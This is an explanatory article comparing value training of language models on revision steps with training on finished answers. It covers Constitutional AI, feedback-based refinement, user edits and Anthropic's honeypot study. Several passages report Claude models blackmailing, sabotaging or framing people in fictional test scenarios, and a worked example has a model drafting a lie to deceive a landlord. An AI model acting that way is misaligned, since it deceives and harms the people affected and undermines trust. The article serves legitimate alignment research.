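# Training language models on revision steps rather than final outputs to shape their values

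## What a revision trajectory contains and the ways to train on it

After a large language model is pretrained to predict text, developers train it further on examples of how an assistant should answer. This later stage does much to shape the model's values, meaning what it consistently does and refuses to do across many situations. An example usually pairs a prompt with one approved answer, but a person or a model often produced that answer by revising a worse one. A revision trajectory is the ordered record of that process, from the first draft through any critiques and revised versions to the approved answer. Developers could train on the whole trajectory instead of only the approved answer. Whether doing so gives a model values that hold up better in new situations is an open question, and most of the relevant experiments are in mathematics, code and general question answering.

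### One record

Suppose a tenant has a cat, the lease forbids pets, and the landlord is coming to inspect the flat. The tenant asks a model for a message that will keep the landlord from finding out. The model drafts one that postpones the inspection by inventing a damp treatment. A reviewer, who may be a person, another model or the same model under a different prompt, writes a critique saying that the message deceives the landlord and that the answer should not help with that. The model's first revision is one line, "I can't help with this." The reviewer objects that this avoids the lie but leaves the tenant with no idea what to do about the cat before the inspection. In its second revision, the model declines to hide the cat and offers a letter asking the landlord for permission to keep it, with an extra deposit against damage, and the reviewer approves.

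Call the prompt $x$, the deceptive draft $y_0$, the critique of it $c_0$, the curt refusal $y_1$, the critique of the refusal $c_1$, and the honest letter $y_2$. The trajectory is then

$$(y_0,\; c_0,\; y_1,\; c_1,\; y_2).$$

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for attempts at mathematics problems. Final-only training keeps only $x$ and $y_2$.

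### How a model trains on a text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its probability for a whole answer is the product of these steps, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, build their survey of the field on that factorisation. In logarithms the product turns into a sum:

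$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it in the answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters so that chosen target texts become more probable. The trainer minimises a sum of negative log-probabilities, and can multiply each token's term by a switch $m_t$ that is either 0 or 1:

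$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The row of switches is called the loss mask. The model is trained to produce only the tokens whose switch is 1. Tokens whose switch is 0 stay in the context and still affect the predictions that follow. Developers routinely mask the prompt because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, loss on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The mask matters more with a revision trajectory, because it lets the model read the story about the damp without being trained to write it.

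SFT can only push texts up. Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and raises the probability of one relative to the other. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced with this loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

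The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the training holds the model to the copy. The difference $\Delta(y)$ measures how far an answer's log-probability has moved since the start. At the start neither answer's has moved, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the honest letter by 2 and lowered that of the deceptive draft by 3, the bracket comes to 0.5 and the loss to about 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so it would be the same if the letter's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the draft's by 7. This is how the failure known as likelihood displacement can arise.

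It also matters who wrote the text. Data are on-policy when the current version of the model in training produced them, and off-policy when they come from a person, another model or an earlier version. The landlord record may well be a mixture, with a draft from the model itself and a letter from a stronger one. Even the model's own draft becomes off-policy once training has changed the model enough that it would no longer write it. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports gains in 10 of 14 settings when a model trained on pairs of its own answers. With pairs from a different model, gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. Off-policy data can still be useful. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared training on rewrites of the same answers by GPT-4.1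 and by the small model in training. GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled the intended trait more strongly, but the small model's own rewrites did less damage to its score on a hard science test.

Revision data can cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it later handles. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) fine-tuned a model on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a right one, so the model never had a correct answer to revise in training. In use, it sometimes did, and it turned around 38% of those correct answers into wrong ones. An editor trained only on bad letters to landlords might likewise make a good letter worse.

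### Seven kinds of training example

The landlord record yields at least seven kinds of training example. The table's middle column shows what the model is given as context but is not trained to produce.

| Form | In view, no loss | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Final-only | $x$ | Raises $y_2$ |
| Every revision as a separate answer | $x$ | Raises $y_1$ in one example and $y_2$ in another |
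| Editor training | $x, y_0$ in one example; $x, y_1$ in another | Raises $y_1$ after the draft, $y_2$ after the refusal |
| Chain training | $x$, plus any parts the trainer masks | Raises $y_0, c_0, y_1, c_1, y_2$ as one continuous text, less the masked parts |
| Critique only | $x, y_0$ in one example; $x, y_1$ in another | Raises $c_0$ after the draft, $c_1$ after the refusal |
| Adjacent pairs | $x$ | Raises $y_1$ relative to $y_0$, and $y_2$ relative to $y_1$ |
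| First-against-last pair | $x$ | Raises $y_2$ relative to $y_0$ |

These forms differ most in how they treat the curt refusal. A developer who uses every revision as a separate answer gets twice the data, but also teaches the model that "I can't help with this" is a good reply to the tenant. Adjacent pairs rank the refusal above the lie and below the letter, while a pair made of only the first and last answers leaves it out.

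*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses editor training to make answers more helpful, harmless and honest. The editor is a small, separate model that corrects another model's output. Its loss is the SFT loss with the original answer $y_o$ added to the input, $-\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$, where $y_c$ is the corrected answer and $\mu_\phi$ the editor. The model that writes the first answer never changes, so any improvement in values belongs to the two models together. Ji and colleagues first trained the editor to copy answers unaltered, and they left answers that already met their principles as they were, which should give some protection against the editor making good answers worse.

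Critique-only training goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which masked the source passage, the topic and the answer being critiqued, and trained only on the human-written critique.

Chain training leaves the trainer with the most decisions. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, applied no mask and got one model that could draft, criticise or revise as needed. Han and colleagues masked the first answer whenever it was wrong and trained on the critique and the revision. Their rule does not fully settle the landlord case, where the first revision is better than the draft but still not good. A cautious trainer would mask both the draft, which is a lie, and the first revision, which is a refusal, and train on the two critiques and the final letter.

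How the forms relate becomes clearer from the factorisation that Han and colleagues give for a trajectory. For the landlord record, in logarithms, it reads

$$\log p(y_0 \mid x) + \log p(c_0 \mid x, y_0) + \log p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c_0) + \log p(c_1 \mid x, y_1) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1, c_1).$$

Chain training raises the whole sum, critique-only training raises the terms in $c$, and editor training raises terms similar to those in $y_1$ and $y_2$, usually without the critique. Masking the draft removes the first term. The sum does not include $\log p(y_2 \mid x)$, the quantity that final-only training raises. This is the log-probability of writing the honest letter straight away, without a draft or critique, and it is what matters when a deployed model answers directly. Chain and editor training can change it only indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters to revise and to answer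 directly. Whether training on revisions improves a model's first answers therefore depends on generalisation, which the loss function does not guarantee.

It is also unclear whether training on a long sequence of revisions works better than training on single edits. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite the software around another model. Training on successive revisions was not consistently better than training on individual ones, and the two performed nearly equally in question answering.

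### Why the steps might help

The steps are worth keeping partly because they show what the reviewer rejected. A finished answer is consistent with many rules. A model would write the honest letter if it had learned never to help deceive a third party, but it would write the same letter if it had learned that landlords deserve formal letters, or that any mention of a lease calls for a request for permission. Researchers at Anthropic argue more generally that demonstrations underspecify the intended generalisation, especially when the aim is to teach complex principles. Showing the deceptive draft alongside the letter excludes some of the wrong rules, and adding the refusal also excludes "when in doubt, decline". The contrast helps less if the two texts also differ in length, tone and layout, because nothing in the pair indicates which difference mattered. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues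 (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore built their preference pairs by sampling an answer from the model and having a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible.

The steps also contain the reasons for the changes. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the value of a stated reason on a deliberately trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers with boxes and then asked it about other things, such as gift advice. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer opened with a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% when they also masked the boxed answer, so that the model never trained directly on producing the box. However, a neutral control sentence that didn't mention boxes still brought the rate to 62.5%, which de la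 Fuente and Conmy cannot explain. Part of the benefit evidently comes from something other than the content of the reason.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to values. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation only lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But those explanations were part of the finished answers, so a developer could include reasons without training on a revision trajectory, for example by having the honest letter open with a sentence on why hiding the cat would wrong the landlord.

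A third argument is that training on revisions can teach a model to recover from mistakes. In SFT on finished texts, every token the model learns to write follows a faultless beginning. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequence, known as exposure bias, in which the model gets no training in how to recover from its own off-distribution states and errors can grow as it writes. A model that has already begun on the damp treatment, perhaps because a user talked it into the opening sentence, has no example of how to turn back. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that such examples can help in synthetic school mathematics. They pretrained small models on solutions with inserted false steps, each followed at once by a marker for going back and then by the right step. On one set of the hardest problems, these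 models reached 94% accuracy, compared with 78% for models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free data.

### The case for finished answers alone

The rival view is that a good enough set of final answers already teaches everything the steps could. If the set includes honest letters, firm refusals where nothing honest would meet the request, and ordinary help where no one would be harmed, a model can learn from the contrasts between examples, and the drafts add little. This view draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and later training merely brings them out. *LIMA* (2023) argued for the hypothesis by showing that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could make a strong pretrained model competitive on a wide range of prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how little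 information the adaptation can take. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised one pretrained model to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, where no pretrained model in the study had scored above 30%.

This is good evidence that pretrained models need little help to show what they can do, but weaker evidence about values, because the 2026 tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. LIMA often gave weak answers to adversarial prompts, which is where we would most want values to hold.

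Proponents of the rival view also warn that training on drafts may teach the faults in them. Ye and colleagues note that a model trained on mistakes may learn to make them, but that masking the mistakes might amount to training on correct text. Their results were reassuring about the first risk, since masking proved unnecessary even with errors inserted at a rate of 50%, and models trained on a 20% error rate retracted a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Han and colleagues, however, fine-tuned on whole wrong answers followed by corrections and found that results fell on every benchmark without masking.

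The difference probably comes from where the errors occur. Ye and colleagues scattered random errors through their solutions, so a correct step usually remained the most likely next step. In a set of revision trajectories like the landlord's, the flawed draft always comes first. Without a mask, chain training on such a set teaches the model to start with a flawed answer every time. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by including trajectories in which the first answer was right and the critique confirmed it.

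Training on revision steps is also harder to make work after pretraining, which is when developers usually train for values. Ye and colleagues found their gains by including corrections in pretraining. When they took a model that had seen only error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on corrections with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters, accuracy did not significantly improve. Updating all the parameters did work, but needed about as much data as pretraining. When Han and colleagues used SFT on their trajectories, average scores fell on two of three models, from 43.6 to 39.2 and from 34.1 to 26.5. Those two models recovered only with reinforcement learning, which brought them just above their starting scores after its first stage and some 4 to 6 points above them after its second.

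### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the apparent support for training on revisions shows that revising can clearly produce better data, which is compatible with training only on final outputs. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, and had Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it intends Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the resulting model's misbehaviour rate was 19%, about nineteen times the rate with it. But the model was trained only on the rewritten responses, not on the originals. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of having a model revise its answers against written principles, also trained only on finished responses. In mathematics, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, kept a model's correct solutions, had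 it retry the failed problems with guidance, and used expert solutions only where that did not work. Training on the results beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on five benchmarks, again without including the failed attempts.

Whether the model should train on the revising itself is harder to establish. Jin and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by training two models on data from about 1,000 prompts, each with a response, a human critique and a human revision. One model trained on the full sequence and the other on only the revised answers. The full-sequence model had a win rate over the other of 64% with human judges and 70% with GPT-4 as judge. But it also wrote a draft and a critique before each answer at test time, while the other model answered directly, so its advantage may come from the extra writing rather than from any change that training made to its first response.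 The judges also rated general quality rather than values.

To isolate the effect of training on revision steps, an experiment would train two models on the same prompts and approved answers, with the same total amount of text, but include the drafts and critiques for only one. Both models would then answer directly, without revising first, on requests unlike any in the training data. For example, a seller might want help describing a car without mentioning its failing gearbox.

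## Producing revisions and training on the finished answers alone

Developers who revise a model's answers usually train only on the finished versions. Training on the revision steps has to beat this baseline, which is strong. In the best-documented case for values, training on about 3 million tokens of rewritten answers cut a model's rate of misbehaviour in tempting test scenarios from 22% to about 1%.

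### Constitutional AI's supervised stage

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful outputs. They started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. The model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers then appended a request to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer, and the model wrote a critique. Next, they appended a request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model wrote a revision.

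In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model's draft recommends an app. The model then writes a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and a revision advising against it. The researchers removed the draft, the critique and the requests for the critique and revision, then joined the revision directly to the user's prompt. The result had the same format as any other prompt and answer, so they could repeat the process. Each pass used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, so successive critiques could cover different faults. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers gave it worked examples of both.

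"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" ran four revision passes on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. To preserve helpfulness, the paper also included two unrevised answers from a model trained to be helpful for each of 135,296 ordinary requests. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture for one epoch.

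In the paper's overview, Bai and colleagues describe training on the final revised responses, but in the methods section they specify training on the revisions from every step, each as a separate answer. In the landlord example, this would put both the curt refusal and the honest letter in the training set. This was less of a problem for Bai and colleagues because their revisions were rarely evasive and the first one usually removed most of the harm.

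Later revisions weren't always better, so a trainer who kept only the last one might not have the best answer. One published trajectory starts from a question about how to steal from a grocery store. In the first revision, the model advises against theft and mentions food banks. In the next critique, it calls this answer perfect, and its second revision barely differs. The third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth critique, the model objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation hadn't mentioned children.

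Scores from preference models, which learn from human comparisons to rate answers, show a similar trade-off. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell, though Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained one. They found it more harmless but less helpful than the helpful-only model, and less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. It became more harmless than that last model only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, for which the supervised stage was mainly a preparation.

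Bai and colleagues also tested whether they could skip the critique, by having models of several sizes rewrite the draft directly and comparing the harmlessness scores of revisions made with and without one. Small models generally produced more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models the difference was barely noticeable, although critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally more harmless than its drafts. A large model's critique may therefore do little more than prompt another attempt.

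This matters to anyone who plans to train on the critiques, because a good revision does not prove that the critique before it was right. The test also compared only the critiqued and direct revisions, not models trained on them.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

A model wrote the critiques in Constitutional AI, but people wrote them in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). In its method, imitation learning from language feedback, a person writes down what is wrong with a model's draft. A model then writes several refinements using that feedback, and a scoring model picks the one that best incorporates it. Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the original model to produce the chosen refinement from the input alone. Scheurer and colleagues regard the supervised stage of Constitutional AI as the same method with feedback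 from a model.

Their derivation makes clear where the steps drop out. Let $c$ be the input, $x_0$ the draft, $f$ the feedback and $x_1$ a refinement. The refinements come from the distribution

$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{f,\,x_0} \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid x_0, f)\; p(f \mid x_0)\; \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model that writes the draft, $p(f \mid x_0)$ describes the person who comments on it, and $\pi_\psi$ is the model that refines it. The sum runs over every draft and comment that could have led to $x_1$.

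Scheurer and colleagues want the trained model to match a distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its quality. They simplify by treating $q_c$ as constant, and they then make the weighting by quality so steep that only the best refinement for each input, $x_1^*$, counts. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c).$$

Training on the finished answers alone leaves out the drafts and the feedback. Two revision histories that end in the same text therefore have the same effect on the model, even if one reviewer objected to a lie and the other to a spelling mistake.

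The developers of imitation learning from language feedback have nonetheless described it as supervising the process and not just the outcome. They argue that feedback determines the target of each training update, so people guide what the model learns at every step, whereas in reinforcement learning from human preferences the model may learn any behavior that scores highly, including flattery. This is a fair point about the process of training. But process supervision usually means supervising the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and here the model does not train on those steps. The loss covers only the finished answers, so by that measure the method is final-only training. Its developers also suggest that people could comment on each step of a chain of reasoning, which would come closer to the usual meaning.

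The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators named the most important shortcoming in each of 5,000 drafts and wrote their own summaries. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on different versions of the data, and human judges compared the results with human-written summaries. The judges preferred the model's summaries 31.3% of the time after training on refinements, 28.9% after training on the annotators' summaries, and 27.3% after training on the unrevised drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the ranking is only suggestive.

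Oddly, the annotators' summaries came second as training data, even though judges rated them above the refinements as texts. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the refinements were easier for the model to imitate, since GPT-3 gave them a higher probability even before training. But contrary to their expectations, training on refinements moved the model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did.

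They also measured how much the feedback contributed. Judges preferred the refinement to the draft 59.4% of the time when the model was simply told to improve the draft, 63.9% when it was also given the feedback, and 69.1% when a model also picked the best of five refinements. Well over half of the gain from a single refinement thus came from the second attempt rather than the feedback, much as Bai and colleagues found with large models.

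Feedback mattered more in programming, where each bug needs its own fix. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) applied the method to short Python problems and raised the share of problems a model solved on its first try by 10 percentage points. The resulting share was 14 points higher than with fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions. Correctness dropped steeply when the feedback was unhelpful or irrelevant.

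### "Difficult advice" at Anthropic

We can learn little about values from the evidence on summaries and code. Kutasov and colleagues worked on a failure that plainly involved values. Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or sabotage. The researchers attribute this largely to the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not carry over to an agent with tools.

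Their first remedy was to train on transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar honeypots, using a model to judge which transcripts to keep. This did little, and filtering by a preference model's scores instead did even less. They then generated transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to be transparent and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. These transcripts were more effective, and the assistant explained its ethical reasoning more often in them. The advantage held when they cut the datasets to the same number of transcripts.

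Training so close to the test may fix the symptom and leave the underlying problem alone. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a different dataset, "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They made it in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
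3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it, for instance because real users rarely introduce themselves by name.
5. Sample a response, with a system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Show the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

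In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The finished response gives no threshold and explains why the decision belongs to the people who run the grid. It suggests full automation only for low-impact, easily reversed actions.

The table gives the average misbehaviour rate of Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of honeypot.

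| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts, sampled with the best extra instruction | about 3% |
| The same method, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4, the prompt rewrite | 2% |
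| Difficult advice without step 6, the response rewrite | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice data left the model only three points below its starting rate, even though the system prompt used to generate the step 5 responses already pointed towards the constitution. A comparable instruction had been enough for the honeypot transcripts, which closely resembled the test, but not for the advice data, where the model had to apply what it learned from conversations about a user's dilemma to its own actions as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues credit the advice data's success to the ethical reasoning in it, but they do not analyse what the rewrites changed. The most likely explanation is that the rewritten responses gave fuller reasons, though a difference in length or style could also have contributed.

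The model trained on difficult advice also did better overall than those trained on honeypots on an older automated assessment, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on honeypots, rarely blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These two models differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is more informative.

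The comparison with and without step 6 tests rewriting only as a way to make better data, as does Scheurer and colleagues' comparison between refinements and unrevised drafts. No model in Kutasov and colleagues' study trained on a first response together with its rewrite, either as one text or as a preference pair. The fine-tuning runs used finished transcripts, other runs used synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the reinforcement learning runs rewarded good behaviour. Many of the synthetic documents had gone through a review that began with a list of their problems, but the training data contained only the improved versions. The closest any model came to training on a flawed text and a better response to it was a variant that paired well-behaved responses with a system prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Kutasov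 and colleagues report that this lowered misbehaviour further. However, the model was learning to resist a bad instruction, which may be quite different from learning to repair a bad draft.

The missing comparison would need little new data, because steps 5 and 6 already supply a draft and a revision for every prompt. But it would need harder tests, because the baseline misbehaves in only about 1% of these honeypots, which leaves almost no room for another form of training to do better.

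### Who writes the revisions

Having a model revise its own answers takes only computing time, which is how Bai and colleagues could produce 731,000 revisions. The main risk is that the model will miss the same faults when revising that it missed when writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, looked for this problem in fiction and creative non-fiction. They had three language models find and rewrite the weak passages in their own paragraphs, following examples of professional edits. Professional writers then ranked the versions without knowing their origin. The average rank, where 1 is best, was about 1.5 for paragraphs edited by other writers, 2.0 for those edited by the models and 2.5 for the unedited ones.

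The model's rank did not improve when writers chose the passages and the model only rewrote them. The models were good enough at finding faults but weaker at repairing them. They simplified overwrought prose effectively but mostly failed to supply missing detail. If this holds for values too, a model revising the landlord message might reliably delete the lie but fail to add an offer of a deposit.

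A stronger model can help by writing the revisions when the model in training isn't a capable editor. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specified offensive words from a sentence, and the largest model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while the smaller ones did so at most 8.2% of the time. Much smaller models can edit well today, but a stronger reviser can still help with any task near the limit of a model's ability. However, the stronger model's text is off-policy, and de la Fuente and Conmy found that such rewrites can do more damage to a model's other abilities.

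A stronger model is also the wrong choice if it has worse values. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

Human revisions cost much more than a model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 for every 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. At that rate of $4 a paragraph, the revisions in Constitutional AI would have cost about $2.9 million. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on 5,000 annotated summaries and the human evaluations. Writing a comment takes less work than a full rewrite. So does marking the good and bad spans of an answer, though that format is better suited to preference pairs. Human feedback can be worth the extra expense. In the Python experiments, it led to far higher pass rates than feedback from a model, although refinement became less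 effective when a comment covered several bugs at once.

Human revisers also disagree. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three writers, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The writers agreed moderately on which passages needed work, but much less on what was wrong with them. This variety may be welcome in fiction, but in training for values it could mean that one reviser approves the curt refusal to the tenant while another insists on the letter. Training a model on both sets of finished answers would give it no information that the revisers followed different standards.

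Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that users of writing and coding assistants already edit a model's text before they use it, so these revisions are free. They measure how bad an answer is by the number of tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace. An edit doesn't come with a reason, so their system uses a model to infer one, such as a liking for bullet points, and adds it to later prompts. The system does no fine-tuning, partly because changing a model for each user could invalidate the safety testing done before release.

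A more basic problem for values is that user edits are good evidence of what users want, which includes things they should not get help with. If answers are judged by these edits, the ideal answer is the one the user leaves alone. The tenant might well have sent the story about the damp treatment unchanged, and might have edited the honest letter until it deceived the landlord.

Many dissatisfied users don't edit or complain. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to chat with language models and privately note their reactions. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages users sent. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers and used each original and its rewrite as a DPO pair. On a benchmark of general helpfulness, training on rewrites guided by the private notes raised a small model's win rate from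 22.5% to 48.1%, compared with 43.6% for rewrites guided by the messages. The notes were the better source of feedback, but collecting them means recruiting people to write down their thoughts.

Users who do edit may fix only what bothers them most. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed what this does to final-only training. They assume that users are more likely to turn a worse answer into a better one than the reverse, and derive the bound

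$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert .$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution after users have edited those answers, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal distribution. The bars measure how far apart two distributions are. Whatever draft the user starts from, a single edit produces the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, one round of editing closes at least four fifths of the gap between the model and the ideal. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, the bound guarantees only a twentieth. A model that perfectly imitates the edited answers is still as far from the ideal as those answers are, and more data of the same kind will not close that gap.

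Misra and colleagues tested the prediction with a language model playing the user. Thorough users edited each answer to satisfy all their style preferences, while partial users addressed only some of them at a time. After training, a thorough user edited the new model's answers. The table shows how much editing the answers still needed on average, relative to their length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
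|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited answer over draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

In summarisation, training only on final answers (SFT) worked well with data from thorough users but brought almost no improvement with data from partial users. DPO also trains on the draft, so it can learn the direction of an edit even when the edited answer is still poor, and with partial users it beat SFT on both tasks. With thorough users, however, DPO made summaries worse than those of the untrained model, and DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Combining the SFT and DPO losses gave by far the best summaries, but did not improve on the untrained model for emails with partial users.

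## Training on the sequence of edits

A model trained on a draft and its edited version as a preference pair learns which text is better, but has to infer what changed. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write out the changes as well, a method they called Second Thoughts. Of the early work, theirs bears most directly on whether revision steps teach values, because it used datasets about morality and compared training with and without the edits. Training on the edits made a small model better at repairing bad answers, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it also improved the model's first answers.

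### Computing the edits

Each training example starts from a situation, a bad response to it and a good one. The datasets don't record the edits that would turn the bad response into the good one, so Liu and colleagues compute them. They allow three operations on single tokens (insert, delete and replace), assign each a weight, and look for the sequence of operations with the lowest total weight. This is the edit-distance problem, which dynamic programming solves first for short opening segments of the two texts and then for progressively longer ones.

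Let $s_i$ be the $i$-th token of the bad response and $t_j$ the $j$-th token of the good one. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ tokens of the bad response into the first $j$ tokens of the good one. Then $D(0,0)=0$ and

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j)+c_{\text{del}}\\ D(i,j-1)+c_{\text{ins}}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c_{\text{rep}}\,[s_i\neq t_j]\end{cases}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match, so keeping a token adds nothing to the total. Once the algorithm has filled in every $D(i,j)$, it traces a path back from the last cell to the first, and the choices along that path form the chain of edits.

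For example, if a cashier hands someone too much money, the bad response might be "kept the change" and the good one "returned the change". Each word is one token here. With weights of (1,1,1) for inserting, deleting and replacing a token, replacing "kept" with "returned" has a total weight of 1, while deleting one and inserting the other has a total weight of 2. The other two words match, so the algorithm chooses the single replacement. With weights of (1,1,2), both chains total 2, and the algorithm's tie-breaking rule decides between them. If the rule prefers deletions and insertions, the chain becomes "delete *kept*, insert *returned*".

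Liu and colleagues used five settings, which price the two chains as follows.

| Costs (insert, delete, replace) | Replace "kept" | Delete "kept", insert "returned" |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1,2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,2,1) | 1 | 3 |
| (2,1,1) | 1 | 3 |
| (1,2,3) | 3 | 3 |

For a one-word change, none of the settings gives the two-step chain a strictly lower cost. In a longer rewrite, different settings can lead the algorithm to choose different chains without any tie. Under (1,1,1), it turns "kept the change" into "change went back" with three replacements, at a total cost of 3. Keeping the word "change" would take two deletions and two insertions, for a total of 4. Under (1,1,2), the three replacements would total 6, so the algorithm keeps "change" and edits around it.

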